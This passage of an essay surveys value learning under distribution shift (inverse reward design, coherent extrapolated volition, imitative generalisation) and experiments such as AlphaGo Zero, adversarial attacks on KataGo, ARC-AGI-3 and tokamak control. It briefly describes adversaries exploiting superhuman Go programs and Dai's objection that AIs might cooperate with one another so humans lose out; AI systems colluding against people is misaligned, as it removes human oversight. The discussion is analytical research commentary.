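Then she buys a sonar set, and the chance of a full net rises to 90%. Under A, a trip is still worth 1 and she should keep mending nets. Under B, a trip is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and she should go to sea. An assistant that had learned the wrong reward would now give her bad advice, even if it had predicted her choices perfectly for years.

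More observations from before the sonar would not have helped. Suppose she chooses somewhat randomly, following the same logistic formula that developers use for reward models. Under both rewards, she would then go to sea on 45% of mornings, because the formula uses only a trip's average reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that even noisy choices cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only in how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results. This ambiguity is harmless while the odds stay the same, but it can matter once they change.

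One remedy is to watch people under varied conditions. Under reward B, the fisherwoman would prefer the sea whenever the chance of a full net is above 60%, so observing her choices during a few weeks of better fishing would distinguish B from A. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to results, and proves that a small number of experiments would identify the reward as far as is theoretically possible. Some ambiguity would remain because doubling every reward never changes what a perfectly rational person chooses, but that ambiguity would be harmless for the same reason.

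Their experimenter sees exactly how the person would act in each environment. A real observer sees a limited number of choices, so the environments also have to differ enough to make the difference in behavior detectable. If the sonar raised the chance of a full net only from 50% to 51%, reward B would predict 45.5% of mornings at sea instead of 45.0%. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 40,000 mornings, or 110 years. If the sonar raised the chance to 90%, reward B would predict 65% of mornings at sea, and 26 mornings would be enough.

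*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives conditions under which a reward learned from a limited number of demonstrations carries over when the odds of each action's outcomes change. If the demonstrations come from at least two experts who want the same thing but act in sufficiently different environments, the reward can carry over to any odds. With a single expert, the result covers only small changes in the odds.

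People have lived in deserts, on ships, in monasteries and under siege, and their behavior has revealed a lot about what they want. This gives some reason for optimism about inferring their values for new situations. However, researchers can't observe people in the conditions of a domain without precedent, so behavioral evidence doesn't cover those conditions. Researchers could ask people what they would do there, but the answers would depend on how well people can predict their own behavior.

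### Telling preferences from mistakes

The fisherwoman always chose well by her own standards, apart from some randomness. Real people make systematic mistakes, and a system that learns from them has to decide which choices to count as mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour π:

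p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. If a man keeps missing his train because he leaves home at 8.40, the sensible explanation is that he wants to catch it and underestimates the walk. But three other explanations fit his behaviour equally well: he might be perfectly rational and want to leave at exactly 8.40, he might want the opposite of everything he does and be perfectly bad at getting it, or he might want nothing and leave then out of habit.

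Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three odd explanations are each almost as simple as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of what the man does. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify both a desire and a pattern of errors.

This is a strong result against learning values from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one against learning them from behaviour plus some assumptions, as people do every day. If a man runs for a train and swears when the doors close, we assume he wanted to catch it. Developers could build in such assumptions, or a language model could learn them from human writing, in which people often admit to mistakes.

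In a new domain, though, the assumptions may fail too. If the first settlers on Mars stopped holding funerals, an observer would have to decide whether they were neglecting something they still cared about or had come to care about something else, and the settlers themselves might not be sure.

### Treating instructions as evidence

Developers can also tell a system what they want by writing a reward, although they usually write it with particular situations in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the system treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant.

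Their main example is a robot that crosses rough ground to reach a target. The designer knows about grass and dirt paths, and she writes a reward that works well on maps containing both. She doesn't think about lava because none of those maps contains it. The robot is then used on a map that has lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work in the environment they have in mind:

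P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

The quantity on the right is how much *true* reward a robot would earn on the training maps by following the *written* reward. A higher β means a more careful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which true rewards the designer could plausibly have intended.

Suppose the true value of a lava square might be +5, 0 or −100. The training maps had no lava, so the written reward would have worked equally well on them in all three cases. The robot should therefore be as uncertain about lava after reading the reward as it was before. It does learn something about grass, because a designer who hated grass would probably not have written a reward that sent her robot across it.

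The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. Crossing one square of lava might carry a penalty of 100, so the robot takes a detour along the dirt path, where the penalty is perhaps 1. A robot that followed the written reward literally would assign lava a penalty of 0 and drive across it. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had to infer the type of ground from sensor readings.

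Caution had little downside here because the robot could take a dirt path around the lava. On Mars, every route may cross something that was absent from training. If each unfamiliar square might be worth anything from +5 to −100, a robot that plans for the worst case will choose the route with the fewest such squares, almost regardless of where it leads, and will often stay where it is. Because it ignores the possible +5, it will also pass up discoveries that could have been very valuable. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying oxygen that someone needs.

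The robot could reduce these drawbacks by asking the designer about lava. She had never considered the question, but she would know the answer at once, because she already didn't want her robot to melt. Inverse reward design works best when the designer already has an intention like this for the robot to infer. If the robot asked her how a Martian settlement should divide a dead settler's share of the air supply, she might have no answer, or only one she made up on the spot.

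### Whether human values contain an answer

People's goals depend on their concepts, which sometimes turn out not to fit the world. Peter de Blanc (2011) examined this problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. When an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, the new model may not contain the things the agent's goal refers to. Until the agent translates the goal into the new model, it can't tell which outcomes to prefer.

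De Blanc suggested matching the agent's old and new models by how they behave. The agent looks for a mapping between old and new states under which the new ones change over time as much like the old ones as possible, then uses that mapping to translate its goal. For example, people once thought heat was an invisible fluid. Someone who wanted more of that fluid in his house could instead want faster-moving molecules, because the two behave similarly in his house.

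This seems like a good answer for heat. It's less useful to someone who wanted to avoid offending the household spirits, because nothing in the new model behaves as the spirits were supposed to. It also gives no way to choose between two new things that resemble the old one equally well. De Blanc thought it would help to learn how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

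Armstrong described a similar difficulty in *Model Splintering* (2020). A concept may rest on several features that have always occurred together, until a new situation separates them. This happened with the concept of death. For most of history, someone whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. With a ventilator, the heart could keep beating after the brain had stopped working. A system that had learned from everything people did before ventilators could have concluded that such a patient was alive or that they were dead, and either conclusion would have fitted the record.

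Armstrong wants systems to notice when a concept has splintered, and then to act cautiously or ask for guidance. This is sensible, since a system that doesn't notice will keep using whichever feature it happened to learn. But noticing the problem doesn't show which feature people cared about.

The change in how death is defined gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped working should count as dead, and many countries now have laws to that effect. An optimist can say that people thought about the new case and mostly found an answer. But the committee's reasons included the demand for organs to transplant, which could hardly have been part of anyone's idea of death a century earlier, and New Jersey still makes an exception for religious objectors. People seem to have settled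 the question partly by discovering what they already valued and partly by making a new decision, which a system trying to infer the answer beforehand could not have found.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, raised a more general worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). He compared human values to a machine-learning model that becomes unreliable under distribution shift. He warned that even a helpful AI might give people new powers so quickly that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. It might also search for what people like most and find things they can't resist.

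There is some evidence that new inventions can have this effect. In the comments on his essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes listed ice cream, social media and fentanyl among the things that strongly trigger human drives although nothing like them existed 100,000 years ago. But Byrnes also points out that many people refuse addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. So people can sometimes protect their values from a new temptation if they know what it will do to them. With opioids, they know this largely because other people's lives were ruined first, so the evidence came late and only after serious harm, as in case (b).

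Dai's comparison doesn't show how unfamiliar a situation can be before human judgement fails. Unlike a simple image classifier, people can notice that a case is strange and take longer over it. This helps only if the case feels strange, and a random answer might feel just like a considered one.

### Values with a doubtful origin

Even a judgement that people hold firmly may be a poor guide if they hold it for the wrong reasons. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are in the same position. Natural selection shaped them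 because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and there's no reason to think that this process tracked moral truth.

The most ambitious version of the argument would undermine every human value. We then couldn't reasonably guess which values an AI should have. Asking it to follow "the true morality" wouldn't help, because that decision would rest on one of the undermined values. But this argument would undermine our values in familiar situations as much as in new ones. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

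Narrower versions are more convincing, and they can matter a great deal in new cases. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds and therefore leave those minds' preferences out when deciding what AI systems should do. If the bias exists only because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, it would be a poor reason to exclude those preferences, but an AI that correctly inferred people's values would still learn the bias.

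A developer might reply that her system should do what people want, wherever their wants came from. Dale and Saad answer that people may want the system to take such arguments into account, or to defer to experts who do. That seems true of some people, but then the system has to predict how they would respond to an argument most of them have never heard. Copying the experts wouldn't be enough, because philosophers disagree about these arguments, often express their views imprecisely, and have written too little about them for a large training set.

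A system that revises its values in response to every debunking argument could also abandon good ones. For example, it might accept that tribal instincts produced our prejudice against other species, then discard the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad therefore think it's better for an AI to change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later.

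One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. In an example test, the members would be three copies of the language model GPT-4, tuned to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in moral duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They would receive fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

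Disagreement among the members would be a useful warning that a new case is hard. If all the members came from the same model, they might share its blind spots, so their agreement would be less reassuring. Like the robot that avoids lava, the parliament is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing isn't safe in combat or on a motorway.

### Asking what people would conclude

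If people's present values don't settle a new case, a system could try to work out what they would decide after much more thought. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky starts with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it's in box A will choose A, but in another sense they want box B. His proposal extends this second sense of wanting to humanity. An AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes only where they agreed.

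Inferring what someone would want can be harder than it is in the diamond example. The chooser there has a causal gap, which one more fact about the boxes would close, and his wish for the diamond never changes. To close a value gap, the process has to change or extend the wishes themselves, and the result may depend on how it does so.

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai describes a range of views and considers all of them plausible. On the most optimistic view, there are facts about what everyone should value, and civilisations that spread across galaxies tend to discover them. A more modest view is that there are at least facts about how to turn drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences, including what to do when old concepts break down. If there are no such facts, each person's reflection might still settle on one answer, or the result could depend on the order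 in which the person met the arguments, or even on whether they drank a cup of coffee first.

Yudkowsky's proposal could survive some disagreement, since the AI would refrain from acting where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted. But if the results of most reflection depended on trivial factors such as coffee, the AI would have very little to act on. There is some evidence of such sensitivity. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected the judgements of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. The participants gave quick answers to a questionnaire, so the effects might disappear after years of thought. They might also grow, if early judgements influence which arguments people later find convincing.

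A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised the related objection that an AI might share ordinary people's values at an ordinary level of intelligence, yet reach very different conclusions once both became far more intelligent, because it started with different assumptions about how to reflect. The fisherwoman's problem is similar, but involves rewards instead of ways of reflecting.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky later called his own proposal unworkable for a first attempt at human-level AI, because what the system would have to learn is too complicated. His objection leaves open whether the idea could work later, as a goal for people who already had safe and capable AI to help them.

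Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes offered something closer to a training method, Christiano in *Learning the Prior* (2020) and Barnes in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). When an ordinary neural network meets a new situation, it generalises in whatever way its design and training happen to favour. Christiano and Barnes want it to generalise as a person would if she could study all the data. The method has three steps:

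1. An AI searches for a set of notes, z, that a person would find plausible and that would help her to predict the known answers.
2. People use the notes to answer a sample of new questions.
3. Developers train a model to predict the answers people would give, so that it can handle the remaining questions.

The best notes are those that maximise

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. The sum adds up how well she could predict each known answer y from its question x with the notes in front of her.

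In the yellow tomato example, the old labels weren't enough to determine whether the tomatoes were ripe. A person who knows that some varieties turn yellow as they ripen would find notes based on that fact more plausible, so the method would use her knowledge as well as the labels.

The method can therefore be only as good as people's sense of what is plausible. For causal questions, that sense has a fairly good record, especially among scientists who can test their ideas. For moral questions, the notes would contain principles, and P_H(z) would measure how attractive those principles seem to people today. If Dai is right that our judgement becomes unreliable in strange circumstances, the method would extend that unreliable judgement.

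The notes might also be far too long for anyone to read. One solution is to divide the work, an idea Christiano developed elsewhere as iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer those, and developers train a better assistant on the combined result. Dale and Saad doubt this will work for moral philosophy, which has no agreed way to split up its questions. They think adding workers could produce more red herrings and confusion over terms. Their objection is strongest for questions like the moral status of digital minds, where each part of the answer depends on the others, and weaker for something like a Martian building code, most of which divides naturally.

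### Trusting a process without knowing where it leads

Byrnes raised the possibility that people don't need to know what they would conclude. They could decide that a certain way of changing values is acceptable and then accept whatever values result. He was replying to a comment from Dai on his essay, which argues that AI systems trained on outcome rewards would have no real concern for people. Dai had asked what would happen if an AI's situation changed faster than its designers could correct its reward.

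Byrnes offered an answer he called a cop-out. We don't know what the next generation of humans will want, but we are generally happy to leave the future to them. Similarly, we could build AI systems with social and moral drives we approve of, probably similar to human ones in some respects. Then we could define "good" as whatever those systems came to want after learning and reflection.

Dai replied that he was happy to trust the next generation only if they couldn't do anything irreversible, such as locking in their values or ruining the biosphere. Until now, later generations have been able to repair the mistakes of earlier ones, and he expects AI to end that very quickly.

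Byrnes then argued, more philosophically, that people who do ethics well combine reasoning with social and moral instincts. If this combination can lead to good results in people, it can do so in an AI that has both. If it can't, we are in trouble anyway. Designers might even improve on human nature by weakening the AI's drive for status, though they might also misunderstand what they were building until it was too late.

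The argument shows only that a good result is possible, but people deciding whether to hand over the future need to know whether one is likely. The comparison with children is also weaker than it sounds, because children inherit their parents' kind of brain and grow up among people. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the human reward system works, so nobody can copy it.

Dai made three further objections:

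- People and AIs might both conclude that they should be selfish in what they value and cooperate only with other powerful agents. The AIs would then cooperate with one another, and humans would lose out.
- We are fairly confident that at least some humans can make progress in philosophy, but we don't know this about AI. An AI might instead learn to produce arguments that people find persuasive.
- There may be moral truths that don't depend on anyone's instincts. In that case, giving an AI the right instincts would matter less than giving it the ability to discover those truths and care about them.

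Byrnes replied to the first objection that friendship and compassion can be basic drives, which people would want to keep no matter how long they reflected. That may be true of many people, but Dai found it plausible that they would choose artificial pleasure instead after enough reflection. Neither could point to anyone who had completed that reflection.

Byrnes and Dai agree more than they disagree about philosophical ability. Byrnes accepts that today's language models shouldn't be trusted to make progress in philosophy far beyond their human-written training data. But he has in mind a future AI that reasons as the brain does, and he notes that humans invented philosophy from scratch. Dai answers that we don't understand how humans did this or what counts as doing it well, so we couldn't check whether an AI had the same ability. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview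 with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One obvious reason to expect a lag is that test suites can check programs and proof checkers can check proofs, but philosophy has no comparable tool.

Dai concluded that people should either wait to build human-level AI until philosophers have settled what morality is, or find a plan that works whichever view is correct. Philosophers may never agree. His earlier condition, that people should avoid irreversible changes, is easier to accept because someone can adopt it without knowing whether reflection converges or whether moral truths exist. It would still have drawbacks, since some irreversible changes may be good and delay can also do permanent harm.

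Byrnes agreed that his suggestion could create a single, irreversible point of failure for the whole future, and called that bad. He still considers it a candidate for the least bad option because he expects human-level AI to need so little computing power that governments won't be able to stop it from spreading. He didn't argue for that expectation in the exchange. If he is wrong and there is time, people can try out new arrangements that they can still reverse. For instance, the founders of a Martian town could write an expiry date into its first charter and let the residents decide what should replace it.

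## Experiments with games played beyond human records

Board games are the clearest example of case (a). Two Go players can always find out who won, whereas the residents of a Martian town might never agree on whether its charter had worked. Because nobody disputes the goal, games are a good place to test how far a system can get beyond the human record. They also show how hard it can be to check such a system, even when the winner is clear.

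### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. People have played it for thousands of years, so the record of games is enormous, but it reaches only the level of the best human players. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned how people play by studying thousands of expert games. It then improved through *self-play*, in which a system generates its own data by playing against copies of itself.

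AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol became famous because it went against conventional Go teaching. AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move, according to a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture. It still played the move because its look-ahead search favoured it. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

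Move 37 shows a drawback of keeping a system close to human behaviour, because a limit tight enough to prevent harmful surprises would often prevent good ones too. If a model of human play gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, a program that always plays that move has a KL divergence from the model of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, for that move alone. Cohen and colleagues limited some of their agents to 10 nats for a whole conversation.

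AlphaGo won the game, but a single win doesn't show that any one move was good. The move's low probability doesn't show it either, since most moves that no expert would choose are bad. Stronger evidence came from programs that played millions of games.

### Learning Go from the rules alone

DeepMind next removed the human games altogether. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training repeats the following loop:

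1. In each position, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. It tries a move more often if the network gives that move a high probability or if the move has led to positions with high values.
2. The search converts the number of times it tried each move into new probabilities, π. These usually favour stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program chooses moves using π and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
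4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over and generates the next set of games.

Step 4 minimises this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part has the same form as the loss in behavioural cloning, except that the network copies the search instead of a person. In the third part, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and c is a small constant. This part discourages large values of θ, which helps keep the network from fitting its data too closely.

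The loop resembles DAgger, with the search as the expert. The search can find better moves than the network's by following the consequences of possible moves, whereas a human expert on Mars would be guessing.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games, or about 19 a second. At one game an hour, the same number would take about 560 years, so the method depends heavily on getting results quickly. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

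A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. Master's training had started from human games, but Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

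Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching ahead during play. Its second version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. When its network chose moves without search, it scored 3,055, slightly less than the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

People still supplied the rules, including the scoring method. The usual ways of scoring Go aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which can score any final position. They used Chinese rules for the matches. The search also used the rules to predict exactly how each move would change the board. Outside games, developers usually have only an imperfect simulator.

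### Agreement with professionals as a test

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, mostly between amateurs. On a collection of professional games, this network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the first AlphaGo Zero network, which had learned by self-play. But within its first 24 hours of training, the self-play program had beaten the human-trained one.

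Anyone who chose between the two players by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker one. Agreement still has some value as a test, because players probably agree more with professionals as they improve from beginner to champion. The larger AlphaGo Zero network, which was also the stronger, agreed with professionals 51.3% of the time, slightly more than the smaller one.

Scoring a system by its agreement with human experts becomes unreliable when the system might be better than they are. A disagreement is usually the system's mistake while it is weaker than the experts, but after it surpasses them, a disagreement might be a mistake or an improvement, and the score penalises both equally. In Go, a match can show which program is better overall. If a system disagreed with doctors about the long-term safety of a new type of drug, developers might have to wait thirty years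 to find out who was right.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in an unusual order. It rediscovered common corner sequences from professional play, and eventually favored new variations that professionals hadn't known. But it was late to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human players learn about near the start. An examiner who gave it a beginner's test partway through training could have greatly underestimated it. Exams for people often rely on the assumption that someone who can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones of the same kind.

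### Teaching grandmasters what a program had learned

If people can learn to understand unprecedented play, they may be able to judge it for themselves instead of waiting for results. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Google quoted a Go player who felt their own play had improved within a week of the 2016 match. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that mastered chess by self-play.

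The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, meaning patterns of activity that accompanied particular ways of playing. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another program and that seemed to go beyond human games. For each concept, they found chess positions that illustrated it well.

Four top grandmasters (the highest title in chess) then tried to solve some of the positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new positions. They improved, and Schut and colleagues concluded that people can learn some things from AlphaZero that go beyond existing human knowledge.

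Four people are too few to show how much other experts would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of problem. The researchers had also selected concepts that were teachable, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

The use of AlphaZero's moves as the answer key is a more serious limitation for other domains. A grandmaster solved a position by finding AlphaZero's move, so the training taught people to predict AlphaZero. That is useful in chess because AlphaZero's victories are independent evidence that its moves tend to be good. Without such evidence, the same training could teach experts to repeat a system's mistakes with more confidence. A city official who learned to predict an AI's plans for a Martian town would understand the AI better but still might not know whether the plans were good.

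### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents missed

Even a long record of victories can be misleading. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

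An adversarial program beat KataGo by steering it into unusual positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned the attack too, and could then consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's earlier results hadn't revealed the weakness because they came from other kinds of games. Strong human players had little reason to try such odd tactics, which a competent opponent would punish. Copies of KataGo shared the weakness, so games between them were unlikely to exploit it or train the program to avoid it. Self-play provides plenty of data about the positions its players reach, but it can cover other positions very poorly.

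If a program wins 100 games out of 100, we can be 95% confident that it loses less than about 3% of the time against opponents who play like the ones it faced. Ten thousand wins out of ten thousand would reduce that figure to about 0.03%, but they still wouldn't measure how the program does against an adversary who plays differently. This is the problem of distribution shift again, except that here the opponent can cause the shift deliberately.

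Lee's only win in 2016 had already hinted at a weakness, since it followed an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. Silver and colleagues also noted that AlphaGo's ratings would be unrealistically high if they came only from games between programs. They included the matches against human champions to correct this, but those matches could not reveal a weakness that no champion had looked for.

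Further training on the attack didn't remove KataGo's weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined three defences:

- The first added examples of the known attack to KataGo's training data.
- The second alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to resist them.
- The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

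The first defence protected KataGo against the original adversary, but none of the three defences held up against newly trained ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle the examples it saw without learning what they had in common. Adding each known failure to a list of requirements could fail in the same way.

This is discouraging because Go should be one of the easier domains in which to make a system robust. As *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out, Go programs already play far better than people on average, and resisting attacks need not make them weaker in ordinary games. Systems that are less skilled, or that must balance several goals, will probably be harder to defend.

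The 97% figure measures how often KataGo lost to an adversary trained to defeat it, not how often a system would fail in ordinary use. An airlock controller on Mars would face no such adversary. But the result shows that a system can still have a severe fault after playing millions of games. It also suggests looking for such faults by rewarding a second system for causing them, which requires somewhere for the first system to fail safely, as KataGo could.

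### Games that are new to the player

AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to master one set of rules, but a system running a Martian town would have only one town to learn from. Some researchers therefore test how quickly AI systems learn games they have never seen. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning.

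ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so the AI can reason for any length of time between them. This makes the test relevant to case (b), where a system can often think at length but can't run many trials.

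Scores rose quickly. In March 2026, the best of the leading models listed by The Decoder scored 0.37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

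That harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the second, where it also reached 99.9% at a lower setting. Many of Astra's losses on the standard harness therefore probably came from how it kept track of earlier turns rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

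It is less clear how new the games were to these models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no proof that it did, but Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

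An earlier experiment with researchers at Duke University found a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness designed by hand for a game its designers knew, but the same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Astra's result is much harder to dismiss because it covers games that ARC Prize doesn't publish and uses a harness with no game-specific instructions. However, Astra was also released after the format became public, and a game with new details can still belong to a familiar type.

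ARC-AGI-3 also still depends on human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* uses gameplay data from 458 participants. At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best performance among ten first-time players. According to its documentation, ARC Prize now uses the median player's performance on each level, or that of the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even.

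The choice of baseline can change a score considerably. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, and an AI finishes it in 24. The AI scores (12/24)², or 25%, against the second-best person and (20/24)², or 69%, against the median. The change in baseline may therefore have contributed to the rise in scores since March, from below 1% to 62.7%, but it probably explains little of it.

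*momom2's shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum commenter, objected that the rules guarantee high human scores. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games requires only that at least two people in ten solved each one, so a typical person might fail many of them. The commenter also complained that the maximum score hides superhuman performance. The second problem is easier to fix, since anyone can compare the action counts. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

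ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Players have to work out the goal for themselves, but this only loosely resembles the value gap because a designer has already chosen the goal and the game signals when they reach it. The designers also kept only games that people had solved. If they added one that nobody could solve, the program could still record whether an AI had won, but there would be no human action count to put in the formula.

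## Experiments in simulated environments

AlphaGo Zero could practise without human games because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. No such rules exist for a fusion reactor, a city street or a Martian town. Developers can instead build a *simulator*, a program that predicts what an action will do in a given situation. A system can practise inside the simulator, where its mistakes do no harm, and gain experience that no human record contains. That experience is more useful the more closely the simulator's predictions match reality.

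Engineers can write a simulator from known laws, such as the equations of motion. Its predictions can be right even for events nobody has seen, if the laws still hold in the new setting and the engineers have left out nothing important. For example, engineers could calculate routes to the Moon before anyone had flown there, because gravity acts on a spacecraft just as it acts on a planet.

When nobody knows the laws governing an environment, or calculating with them takes too long, developers can train a *world model*, which learns from recordings to predict the results of an action. Its predictions are well founded for situations similar to the recorded ones. The less similar a situation is, the more they depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, as with the program that had never seen a labelled yellow tomato.

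### Plasma shapes computed from physics

Fusion researchers have tried both kinds of simulator on similar machines. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Physicists want to know which plasma shapes keep their heat best and damage the walls least, but engineers normally redesign several controllers for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network to do the work of all these controllers on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak whose vessel is 1.5 metres high.

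They considered using TCV's records of past experiments but noted that there was little or no data on previously unknown shapes. Their simulator instead relies on a balance of forces:

J × B = ∇p

J is the electric current density, B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The left side is the magnetic force that holds the plasma in, and the right side is the pressure gradient that pushes it out. The balance applies to new shapes as well as familiar ones. However, the simulator doesn't model how heat spreads through the plasma, and it describes the interior with only a few parameters.

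Training and testing went as follows:

1. The physicists specified targets, such as the plasma's outline, position and total current at each moment.
2. In the simulator, the network read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times per simulated second.
3. A reward measured how close the plasma was to its targets, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network. Breaking an operating limit ended the run with a large penalty.
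4. The team loaded the finished network into TCV's control system and ran it without further adjustment.

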